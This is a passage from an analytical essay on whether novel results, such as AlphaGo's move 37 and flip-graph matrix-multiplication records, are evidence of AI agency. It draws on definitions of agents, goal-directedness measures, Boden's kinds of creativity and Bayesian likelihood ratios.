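Krenn and Anton Zeilinger, his doctoral supervisor, needed several days of discussion to understand the program's design. Krenn had expected each crystal to produce one pair of photons. Instead, either the first crystal produces all four photons or the second one does, and the two possibilities are in superposition. The photons' paths overlap, so the photons appear to have passed through both crystals. Their crystal of origin then becomes one more property that can be entangled. Leonard Mandel had used this technique in a famous experiment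 in the early 1990s, but Krenn didn't know of it, and nobody had connected the technique with this kind of entanglement.

Krenn had assumed the limit of nine, but no law of physics imposed it. The simulator did not include it either, so nothing prevented random assembly from exceeding it. The program's growing toolbox made it more efficient than a purely random search, but contained no information about what would interest a physicist. People worked that out afterwards, generalised the technique by hand, and discovered a link between quantum experiments and graph theory, the mathematics of networks. That link led to predictions that several laboratories have since confirmed.

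### Records since 2022

Researchers have kept improving these results with both kinds of method, often using one to build on the other. In May 2025 DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models rewrite computer programs and an automatic evaluator scores the results. It found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, which can include the square root of −1, with 48 multiplications. The previous best for such matrices was Strassen's 49, from 1969. AlphaTensor's 47 is lower, but AlphaTensor had improved the 4×4 case only for binary arithmetic, according to DeepMind's announcement (quoted in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive, 2025).

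*Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Wood, 2025) lets the random walk move between matrix sizes by adding or removing rows and columns, or by joining two smaller schemes. This improved the results for about thirty sizes. Some searches started from the textbook 2×2 scheme and others from AlphaEvolve's schemes.

One of their examples shows how hard it is to judge a starting point in advance. For a 3×4 matrix times a 4×6 matrix, starting schemes with 58 multiplications led to one with 56, while starting schemes with 60, which looked worse, led to one with 54. A good estimate of distance might have allowed a planner to choose between them, but Kauers and Wood ran the search from both.

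In September 2026 Medley and colleagues found a scheme for 7×7 matrices modulo 2 with 245 multiplications, three fewer than the previous record. Their program takes more than a billion steps a second on one graphics processor. They also proved that, modulo 2, flips and steps that lengthen the scheme are enough to get from any scheme to any other. A multiplication disappears whenever a flip leaves a term equal to zero, so in principle the walk doesn't need a separate search for reductions. The previous records for 5×5, 6×6 and 7×7 matrices modulo 2 also came from flip graphs.

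### One size and all sizes

These results are all for matrices of particular sizes. Other research, described by Quanta Magazine (2022), is on how the number of steps grows as the matrices get larger. Researchers measure this growth with the exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω. The best algorithms for n×n matrices take roughly n^ω operations when n is very large. The textbook method shows that ω is at most 3, and Strassen's shows that it is at most about 2.81. It can't be less than 2, because an algorithm has to compute all n² entries of the product.

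By early autumn 2026 mathematicians had lowered the upper limit on the exponent ω to 2.371177. In October an internal OpenAI model proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, and on 24 November OpenAI published the model's proof that ω cannot be lower, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. OpenAI wrote the result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the Lean version also covers algorithms that use division. It rules out an exponent of 2, which the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had claimed in September.

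A search for one matrix size produces a list of terms that anyone can add up. The list also gives an upper limit for ω, because an algorithm for small matrices can be applied recursively to blocks of larger ones. A scheme with R multiplications for n×n matrices shows that ω is at most log R / log n. AlphaTensor's 4×4 scheme with 47 multiplications gives a limit of about 2.78, though only modulo 2. Getting close to 2.25 this way would require a scheme far too large for researchers to search for directly.

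OpenAI's October proof does not provide such a scheme. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's mathematical results, describes the argument as non-constructive and quotes it as giving "no competitive finite matrix size". Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, later turned it into an explicit algorithm. Pass's method gets the results of c + 2 polynomial multiplications from only c, at the cost of slightly longer polynomials, and repeats the trick many times. For each whole number c from 2 upwards, it can achieve any exponent above

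(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, which is below the old record. With c = 100 it is about 2.261, and as c grows it approaches 9/4. The proof therefore describes an infinite family of algorithms, but those near the limit are useless in practice because they save work only on extremely large matrices.

The lower limit is even further from anything a search for schemes could produce. A walk's failure to find a 3×3 scheme with 22 multiplications doesn't show that none exists, whereas the November proof has to exclude every possible algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of. The proof works by contradiction. Kasanmascheff describes how faster matrix multiplication would allow networks that check lists for repeated items to be compressed below their minimum possible size. The limit on the networks' size is itself a discovery, which the section on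 general-purpose models discusses.

Knowing ω, the exponent for matrices of all sizes, settles little about small ones. Since log R / log n can't be less than 9/4, every scheme for 3×3 matrices needs at least 12 multiplications. *A Structural Proof of the Lower Bound 21 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication* (2026) raises that minimum to 21 for arithmetic modulo 2, but the best known scheme uses 23, and whether 21 or 22 would be enough is still unknown.

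A random walk on the flip graph can find record schemes, but it can't write a proof about every algorithm at once. Its success therefore gives no direct reason to think that a process without foresight could have produced the 9/4 result. The argument about novelty needs a different test for models that write such proofs.

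## What agency and open-world planning mean

The random walk on the flip graph found record algorithms without looking ahead, while AlphaGo did look ahead, but only at Go positions. Whether either program is an agent depends on the definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find no widely accepted meaning of the term, even among the companies that build agents. OpenAI's definition emphasises accomplishing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's emphasises a language model that directs its own process and tool use.

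A present-day language-model agent is a third case, and it fits both descriptions. It is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's database. The model receives a task, selects an action, receives the result, and selects further actions until its output marks the task as finished.

### Changing course when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule a system uses to turn what it observes into actions. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to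 price.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left gets it 30% of the time. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or change the ice so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, going left becomes better. A mouse that learns of the change and switches sides is an agent, while a clockwork mouse that always goes right is not, even though nobody could tell them apart in the original set-up.

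A thermostat fails the test because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on and the room gets colder. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewired heater, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent. The finished policy generally isn't one, because it no longer changes.

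The flip-graph walk is like the thermostat. If longer schemes became the useful ones, it would keep shortening schemes until someone rewrote the program.

AlphaGo is a less clear case. Its networks did not change during a match, but its search worked out the consequences of moves afresh each time. Suppose the designers had changed the scoring in its simulator so that the player with less territory won. The rollouts would have followed the new rule, but the value network would still have given high values to positions that were good under the old one. AlphaGo would have adapted only in part, and probably played badly. Even that partial adaptation would have depended on people changing the simulator. If its training is counted as part of the system, AlphaGo passes the test easily.

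A language-model agent can adapt while its network stays fixed. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that experiments with business software. It edits a field in a record and looks for changes it did not make. If changing the quantity on an order line also changes the line's total, the agent writes a rule connecting the two. It adds, refines and retires these rules as the software changes, but nobody updates the language model. Whether the agent's policy has changed depends on whether "policy" means the fixed network alone or the network plus the rules it has written. Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of dependence, since the choice of variables in their method affects what counts as a decision. It seems more sensible to judge the whole system, because the network and rules together produce the agent's actions.

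*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy et al., 2025) turns the definition into three conditions. The system must generate actions towards some objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. These conditions require an agent to have some freedom in how it pursues its objective, but the objective itself may come from someone else.

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, requires much more for agency, including an intention of one's own and a moment of conscious decision, and concludes that no AI system has it. That is a legitimate use of the word and closer to how people talk about each other. But Rehak rules out agency for any system that gets its purposes from outside, so no behaviour of such a system could be evidence of agency, and the answer would be the same for all three systems here.

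### Four characteristics that come in degrees

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid a yes-or-no definition. They list four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person in between.
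- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built or trained it for a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning means making decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic. Chan and colleagues don't rate the three systems discussed here, but their list gives roughly these results:

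| Characteristic | AlphaGo | Flip-graph walk | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | High: the designers set the goal, and training and search find the moves | Low: the program prescribes every kind of step | High: a short request can leave nearly all the steps open |
| Directness of impact | Low: a person places the stones | Low: people decide what to do with the scheme | High if it can send messages or change records without approval |
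| Goal-directedness | High, towards winning | Low: most steps are random | Usually high, towards the task it has received |
| Long-term planning | High, within one game | None | Often high, across many dependent steps |

AlphaGo rates highly on everything in this list except directness of impact, but the list doesn't measure breadth. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) includes breadth, which it calls generality. It grades systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its environment, and how much that environment matters), goal complexity and generality. It compares AlphaGo with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, when the latter has access to tools.

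AlphaGo and the language model both get a 3 for autonomy, the ability to act without step-by-step help. The language model scores higher than AlphaGo on efficacy, or how much it can affect (3 against 1), on goal complexity (4 against 2), and on generality, or how many kinds of task it can do (3 against 1).

### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify one of these characteristics. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing a goal to a system is justified when it helps predict what the system does. They express a possible goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a value, and measure how much better it predicts the system's choices than random guessing.

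A perfect pursuer of the goal would be a poor model of a clumsy one. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the system could have, and for each level they take the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision, these model policies have the form

π′(d | o) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of d)

where d is an option, o is what the system observes, and β sets how strongly the policy favours better options. With β = 0 the choice is random, and with a very large β it is nearly always the best one. The measure is

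MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ (log π′(d | o) − log(1/n)) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, n is the number of options at each decision, the sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over how the system behaves. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better the best model policy predicts the system's choices than uniform guessing does.

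Suppose a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model gives that direction a probability of 80%, and the average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the mouse's actual moves is −0.50. Giving each direction 50% would average −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A system also scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. A system that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably gets it, because its behaviour is just as predictable.

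MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure on a small grid in which the program had to reach a target without falling off a cliff. They enlarged the target from one square to four and scored the best policy each time. The score was 37.8 with one square and between about 17 and 21 with the larger targets. When many policies would reach a target, reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was pursuing it.

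For AlphaGo, the measure would compare its choices with random legal moves, not with human play. With about 325 points open on the board, a single move can add at most log 325, or about 5.8, to the score for winning. That limit is the same for an obvious move as for one like move 37.

The flip-graph walk scores exactly 0 for every goal if only its random flips count as decisions. If accepting a reduction also counts as a decision, the walk scores above 0 for the goal of finding shorter schemes. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends heavily on such choices.

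The problem is worse for a language model. With enough freedom in choosing the utility function, researchers can make any system that always responds in the same way seem to pursue perfectly the exact text it produces. The goal therefore has to be something outside the output, such as whether a piece of software passes its tests. It also has to include the user's instruction, because an agent that books a flight for one person and cancels a flight for another is consistent only in doing what they ask. Researchers must also be able to run other policies in the same environment, which is easy in a board game and much harder in a working company.

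### Goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so random behaviour and determined pursuit look the same. This is a real limit, but MacDermott and colleagues had largely conceded it. They describe their score as the evidence that a set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

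A more serious difficulty is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or keep it from another mouse. A goal with an added condition often fits the observed behaviour equally well. Sometimes a well-chosen situation can distinguish between two descriptions. AlphaGo gave away points when it was far ahead, which fits the goal of winning but not the goal of winning by as much as possible. But no position on the board could distinguish the goal of winning from the goal of winning as a step towards something else.

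Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the measure does not account for how the rest of the world responds to the agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This objection matters little for the flip graph, but it matters a good deal for a language-model agent that deals with people and other agents.

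They think looking inside the system doesn't help much. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance, which they attribute to the many different ways a network can implement the same goal. But raw weights are particularly hard to interpret, and the section on the inside of systems covers methods that study a network while it runs.

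Rajcic and Søgaard still accept the measures as one more observation, which describes how well a formal model fits a system. Once researchers have fixed the outcome, the setting and the alternatives, different people can calculate the same score. "AlphaGo's moves fit the goal of winning at Go much better than random play does" specifies all three, while "AlphaGo has goals" specifies none of them. People tend to apply the vaguer claim beyond Go, to the outside world.

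### Who supplies the states, actions, rules and goal

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by considering where they would lead. In closed-world planning, people supply the states, actions, rules and goal in advance. Open-world planning leaves some of this work to the system, including the choice of intermediate goals. The two can also differ in who decides when to stop.

| What the task needs | AlphaGo | Flip-graph walk | Language-model agent |
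|---|---|---|---|
| States | Designers: positions on a 19-by-19 board | Designers: correct schemes for multiplying matrices | Mostly the agent, which finds out which files, records or pages matter |
| Actions | Designers: the legal moves | Designers: flips and reductions | Designers supply tools, and the agent decides how to combine them |
| Rules | Designers: an exact simulator of Go | Designers: the algebra behind each step | Partly the agent, from documents or experiments |
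| Goal | Designers: win the game | Designers: use fewer multiplications | A user sets the task, and the agent sets intermediate goals |
| Stopping point | Designers: the rules of Go and a threshold for resigning | Designers: a step limit or a target | Often the agent, within limits on time or money |

The first two columns match in every row that matters here, although AlphaGo plans and the random walk doesn't. A task's difficulty is separate from how open it is. Go is extremely complex but completely closed, while an office task with a dozen steps is partly open if the instructions leave out one of the rules.

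The third column varies from one agent to another. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) describes an agent that predicts what an action would do in a company's software without carrying it out. The effects depend on how the company has configured the software, so the agent looks up the settings that seem relevant, predicts the first change, and uses that prediction to work out the next. AlphaGo looked ahead in a similar way, but its designers had given it a complete simulator, while this agent has to build a substitute from what it reads.

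Planning is more open still for the record-editing agent in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, which discovers rules by experiment. But the researchers chose the software, the kinds of edit the agent could make and the questions it would have to answer, so its actions and goals were largely fixed in advance.

### AlphaGo and animal insight

In *Insightful artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Marta Halina (2021) asks whether AlphaGo solves problems creatively by the standards of comparative psychology, which studies the minds of different species. Psychologists in this field have long had to decide what clever behaviour reveals about an animal they can't question.

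Animal cognition researchers look for insight, which some define as "the sudden emergence of a complete solution without trial and error". In one experiment, food hung from a perch on a string too long for a bird to bring up in one pull. After a few pecks at the string, one raven pulled up a length, stepped on it to hold it, and reached down for more. It repeated this sequence at least five more times without a mistake and got the food on its first trial.

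Halina identifies two abilities that researchers regularly consider critical to insight. One is mental scenario building, the ability to try out actions in the mind before taking them. The other is domain-general understanding, the knowledge of properties, such as weight and rigidity, that apply to many kinds of objects and situations. Someone who understands rigidity can see that a box of tacks could also be a shelf for a candle. People often miss this solution because they think of the box only as a container, a bias psychologists call functional fixedness.

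According to Halina, AlphaGo has the first ability because its tree search can test and reject moves before the program plays one. The search isn't limited to moves that worked in the past. Testing moves this way fits Dennett's description of a creature that tries its hypotheses in an inner world before risking them in the real one.

AlphaGo lacks the second ability. Its world model covers standard Go on a 19-by-19 board, with Chinese rules and 7.5 points of compensation for the player who moves second. Tibetan Go gives extra points for occupying all four corners, and the Korean variant bangneki adds a bet on the margin of victory. Human players can usually adjust to such changes, but AlphaGo could not play these variants successfully. AlphaZero has the same problem. Its method can learn chess, shogi or Go, but each game needs its own rules and training, and a model of one game doesn't help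 with another.

Halina still credits AlphaGo with a kind of creativity. The philosopher Margaret Boden calls creativity transformational when it changes a social group's shared, disciplined way of thinking about a problem. Go players learn from proverbs, but these can also produce functional fixedness. One proverb calls the second line "the route to defeat", yet AlphaGo played long sequences there and changed how professionals think about the game. Halina concludes that even transformational creativity is possible without domain-general understanding.

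That conclusion seems right, and it explains how Lee could call AlphaGo creative without thinking that it chose its own goals. In Boden's sense, a result is transformational because it changes how a community thinks, and a discovery can do that whatever produced it.

Halina uses the case of a crow called Betty to warn about interpreting clever behaviour in general. In a 2002 experiment at Oxford, Betty needed a hooked wire to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, but another crow had flown off with the hooked wire. Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and got the food. One of the researchers suggested that she might understand how hooks work. But she sometimes bent one end of a tool and then used the other, and biologists later found that crows of her species naturally make hooked tools in the wild. Researchers still don't know whether the wild crows follow a fixed routine or do something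 more flexible. Betty's solution was surprising and effective, but to interpret it, researchers needed to know what abilities and tendencies she already had and how she behaved in other trials.

### An agent on the board

A reinforcement learning researcher could object that this overcomplicates a simple idea. In the field's standard textbook, which Chan and colleagues quote, the agent is the learner and decision maker, and the environment is everything it interacts with. The agent chooses actions to maximise reward over time. AlphaGo fits this description exactly. Its search also considers sequences of moves and compares their results, which is planning in the ordinary sense.

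The objection is correct within the game of Go, where AlphaGo was an agent in the textbook's sense. Calling it a mere calculator hides the fact that it planned. But the textbook defines an agent relative to an environment, and AlphaGo's environment was a game. Being an agent in one environment doesn't imply being an agent in a larger one that contains it.

The definition by Kenton and colleagues shows why. Suppose DeepMind had announced during the match that it would delete AlphaGo if it won. A person facing such a threat might well play differently. But AlphaGo's networks received only board positions and features computed from them, so the announcement could not have affected its moves. Neither could the prize money, the audience or anything else in the room. AlphaGo's moves affected the outside world, for example by making Lee think for 12 minutes, but AlphaGo could not choose them to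 have such effects.

AlphaGo could plan only in Go, because every line of play it considered ran through a simulator of Go. The method is fairly general, but as AlphaZero shows, people have to adapt it to each new game. The case for a general planning skill is stronger for a language model, since a single trained network writes software, reads contracts and answers questions about medicine. Skill at one of these tasks may be some evidence of skill at another.

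### A game player that can buy computing time

The boundary is harder to draw for a Go program that can also pay for extra computing time. Suppose its designers add "buy one more minute" to its list of actions, at a price of $20, and make a win worth $1,000. If the program estimates that another minute of search would raise its chance of winning from 60% to 63%, the extra 3 percentage points are worth $30, so it buys the minute.

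This is closed-world planning with one more kind of move, because people supplied the action, its price, its effect and the goal. A news report might still describe it as an AI that spends money to make itself more powerful. AlphaGo did something similar without spending money. It searched for longer when its most visited move was not its highest-valued move.

Now suppose the designers add a button that makes the purchase but don't tell the program what it does. Over thousands of practice games, the program learns that pressing it in difficult positions leads to more wins. The task is slightly open because the program found this rule for itself, though the designers still put the button there.

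In a third version, the program has a computer with an internet connection and a payment account, and its only instruction is to win. It finds out that companies rent computing time, works out that more search would improve its play, and opens an account with one of those companies. It has found the relevant object, action, rule and intermediate goal. This is open-world planning, even though people chose the final goal.

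All three programs could produce the same receipt. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to know what the designers supplied, and they couldn't learn that from the purchase.

The purchases also don't show whether the program buys computing time only in order to win. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects the final result only through certain intermediate variables, and those variables also account for any other connection between the decision and the result, then the decision scores at least as high for the variables as for the result. Here the variables would be the board position and the available computing time. A program that buys time only to win can therefore appear to pursue these variables for their own sake just as strongly as it pursues winning.

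Kenton and colleagues suggest separating the two by breaking the link between the means and the end. A program that took extra time to search only in order to win would stop doing so if the extra search no longer improved its play and it had a chance to learn this.

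## What novelty measures and how far it is evidence of agency

Like the receipt for computing time, a novel output is weak evidence because very different kinds of systems could have produced it. An output is evidence of an open-world planner only if such a planner is more likely to produce it than a narrower system is, and calling the output "novel" doesn't establish that.

### Three meanings of "novel"

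Sometimes "novelty" means that something is new to the observer, so it depends on what the observer already knows. A corner sequence that professionals have played for centuries may amaze a beginner at Go, and Krenn needed days to understand a technique that Mandel had used about twenty years earlier.

Sometimes novelty means being new in history, which is often easy to achieve, though it sounds more impressive. Carchidi (2022) points out in *Do submarines swim?* that many sentences in the article were new to their author and possibly to the whole human species. Go has so many possible positions that even two beginners soon reach one nobody has seen before, and any move they make there is new in history.

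When people call move 37 novel, they usually mean that it was improbable under a model of human behaviour, in this case AlphaGo's policy network. An obvious capture in a new position has never been played before, but it can still have a probability of 90%. Some amateur may well have tried a fifth-line shoulder hit in a similar position, but the move would still be improbable.

Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A 12-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* might compare sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden would call her idea creative even though Shakespeare had it first, because she still had to come up with it herself. By contrast, if an AI system's training data contained its output, or something close to it, the output may be little more than recall, even if it amazes the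 reader.

### Move 37 in bits

Information theory measures the surprise of an event in bits:

surprise = −log₂(p)

where p is the probability that a model gave to the event beforehand. A fair coin that lands heads has a surprise of 1 bit, and each further head adds another. For move 37, p is 1/10,000, so the surprise is −log₂(1/10,000), or about 13.3 bits. That is slightly more than 13 heads in a row.

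A random blunder can score just as high. Suppose the policy network gives ten sensible moves a combined probability of 97% and spreads the other 3% evenly over the remaining 315 open points. Each of those points then has a probability of about 1 in 10,500, which is 13.4 bits of surprise. A program that picked points at random would land on one of them 97% of the time, and those moves would be as surprising as move 37, but it would play terribly.

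Human players are less predictable than "1 in 10,000" suggests, because that is the chance of one particular move. In the same illustration, a strong player who followed these probabilities would play one of the 315 equally unlikely points about three times in every hundred turns.

Surprise also adds up over a long output. If the network gave every move of a 211-move game a probability of 50%, the whole game would have a surprise of 211 bits, though no single move would be surprising. A long proof or computer program is extremely improbable for the same reason. The number of bits measures how improbable an output is under a particular model, and both brilliant and terrible outputs can be very improbable.

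### Boden's three kinds of creativity

For Boden, creativity means being able to produce ideas or objects that are new, surprising and valuable. The requirement of value excludes what Kant called "original nonsense", a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) quotes to explain why most theorists think novelty is not enough. Boden also describes three kinds of creativity, each with its own sort of surprise:

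- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. The result is surprising because it is unlikely, like a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby.
- Exploratory creativity finds something new within an accepted style of thinking. The surprise is that the familiar style had room for it.
- Transformational creativity changes the style itself and produces ideas that had seemed impossible. Chemists assumed that carbon atoms in a molecule formed open strings until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed a ring for benzene.

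The 13.3 bits measure only how unlikely a move is. Boden writes that the deepest creativity upsets expectations "not about probabilities, but about possibilities" (quoted in The Marginalian's *Decoding the Mystery of Intuition*).

Whether move 37 was exploratory or transformational depends on whose rules we consider. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, explains that exploration leaves the rules of the search space unchanged, while transformation alters some of them. The move was exploration for AlphaGo, because its search space stayed the same. For players who had learned to make shoulder hits on the third or fourth line, it broke a rule, which is why Halina could call AlphaGo's effect on Go transformational.

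Even transformational results don't require a planner. Boden describes a team at the University of Sussex that tried to develop electronic oscillators with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a set of designs and keeps those that score best. The algorithm worked on physical circuits instead of simulated ones, and to the team's amazement it produced a primitive radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. The circuit's behaviour depended on the order in which the team had set some switches and on a soldering iron someone had left plugged in. Critics had said that only biological evolution could find a new sense. The algorithm had in effect done so, with no representation of radio waves or of anything else in the room.

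### Was move 37 creative?

Experts disagreed about this within days of the game. The Daily Herald's *What AlphaGo's sly move says about machine creativity* quotes Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, who compared AlphaGo to the chess champion Bobby Fischer, whose early moves also looked foolish until later in the game. "If that's not creative, then what is?" Domingos asked. Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist and author, called the match the latest in a long line of overhyped demonstrations and attributed AlphaGo's play to "clever programming".

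Kaplan is right that AlphaGo's ability came from its programmers' work, but they could not have found the move themselves. Boden makes a similar point about AARON, a program that makes coloured drawings. Its creator, the painter Harold Cohen, said, "I am a first-class colorist. But AARON is a world-class colorist." A program can do only what its code makes possible, and its programmer may have very little idea what that includes.

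Domingos and Kaplan disagree about which processes deserve the word "creative", and so do philosophers. The two do not seem to disagree about how AlphaGo worked. Domingos also said that AlphaGo used no fundamentally new kind of machine learning.

Some philosophers make agency part of the definition of creativity. Stokes and Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, argue that real creativity expresses agency and is more than novelty and value. Berys Gaut supports this kind of view with the case of someone who accidentally knocks over paints in a studio, spilling them onto a canvas and making a beautiful, original painting. Gaut says this person was lucky and not creative.

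In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) argue that creativity should not require conscious, intentional agency. In their view, generative AI has no intentions, but the new and valuable work it produces is no accident because it fits what users ask for. They also counted how often the phrase "creative AI" appears in books and news articles. Its use in books has risen sharply since about 2017, though they acknowledge that some of the writers may be denying that AI is creative. On their account, calling something creative means inferring that its internal organisation enables it to produce new, valuable and surprising things. Signs of intention can support that inference, but so can other evidence.

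This explains the spilled paint rather well. Knocking over the paints again would almost certainly make a mess, whereas AlphaGo's ability in Go let it find strong and unusual moves in game after game.

Under either definition, calling move 37 creative does not help establish agency. If creativity requires intentions, an observer must establish the intentions before calling the move creative, so the move's creativity can't be evidence for them. If it doesn't, a system without intentions can make a creative move.

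### The missing comparison

The low probability of move 37 is strong evidence that AlphaGo did more than imitate strong players. If it had only imitated them, choosing each move as often as they do, it would have played move 37 in about one of every 10,000 such positions. A search that evaluated positions differently from people might play it nearly every time.

The 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move measures how unusual it was by human standards. It isn't equally strong evidence that AlphaGo could plan in the wider world. To learn whether it could, an observer has to compare an open-world planner with a narrow search, meaning a search confined to a domain whose states, actions, rules and goal people supplied. Both can depart from human habits, so the figure doesn't help the observer choose between them.

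### Bayes' rule with numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change a belief. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the rule works.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is an open-world planner and a 90% chance that it is a narrow search, so the odds of a planner are 1 to 9. Suppose also that the observer expects a planner to produce a novel result with probability 0.6 and a narrow search with probability 0.5. A novel result then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. This makes the odds 1.2 to 9 and raises the probability of a planner from 10% to about 12%.

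The same calculation works with a thousand systems, of which 100 are planners and 900 are narrow searches. Sixty of the planners and 450 of the narrow searches produce a novel result. Of the 510 systems with a novel result, 60 are planners, or about 12%.

Now suppose the observer sees something that is 20 times more probable if the system is a planner than if it isn't, perhaps because the system found and used a resource that nobody had told it about. The odds become 20 to 9, and the probability rises from 10% to about 69%. This observation might be only an entry in a log file, yet it is much stronger evidence of planning than a move that astonishes the world but has a likelihood ratio of 1.2.

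The likelihood ratios of novel results can be multiplied together only if the results are independent under each hypothesis, and ten results from one domain usually aren't. If they were, ten results with a ratio of 1.2 each would give a combined ratio of 1.2^10, or about 6.2, which would raise the probability of agency from 10% to about 41%. But once a search has found one new matrix multiplication scheme, we should expect it to find more, whether or not it can plan, because the first scheme shows that the search suits the problem.

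Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of all narrow searches suit their domain and always produce novel results, while the other half never do. Suppose also that 60% of planners always succeed and the rest never do. The probability of ten novel results is then the same as the probability of one, 0.6 for a planner and 0.5 for a narrow search. The ratio remains 1.2, and the probability of a planner stays at about 12%. If each result were instead treated as independent evidence, AlphaTensor's 14,000 different schemes for 4×4 matrices would have a combined ratio of more than 10^1,100, which would make it practically certain that a program for multiplying matrices could plan in the wider world.

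The result also depends on the starting probability, which should reflect everything else the observer knows. AlphaGo's networks received no information from outside the game, so the starting probability of open-world planning is close to zero, and a ratio of 1.2 keeps it close to zero. The calculation matters more for systems whose design is secret or whose abilities nobody has mapped.

Someone who disputes the 0.6 and the 0.5 should ask how often narrow searches produce novel results in that domain. If they almost never do, the ratio could be large. For matrix multiplication, the random walk on the flip graph shows that narrow searches can readily produce novel results.

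### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) formalises this kind of comparison. It describes a system as a device by how it responds to its inputs, or as an agent by the goal it pursues. The paper's program starts with even odds, calculates how probable the system's behaviour is under each description, and applies Bayes' rule.

The test case is a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, each step depends on the triangle's previous step and the kind of cell in front of it. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle takes the best route to one of the balloons but sometimes makes mistakes. Each hypothesis averages over many possible devices or agents, so the rule or balloon doesn't have to be specified in advance.

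The table gives four of their results, with the surprise converted into bits.

| Path | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| In circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | Device, more than 200 million to 1 |
| 100 random steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

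Only the difference in surprise between the two columns is evidence for an agent or a device. The random path is by far the most surprising under both descriptions, at more than 200 bits compared with 13.3 for move 37, but it only slightly favours a device. The direct path to a balloon is the least surprising of the four for an agent, and it favours an agent by about 940 to 1.

The clumsy route to a balloon is also informative. It took nearly twice as many steps as necessary, but the balloon was hard to reach, and a system that only reacted to the next cell would have been unlikely to get there. The method therefore doesn't require good play.

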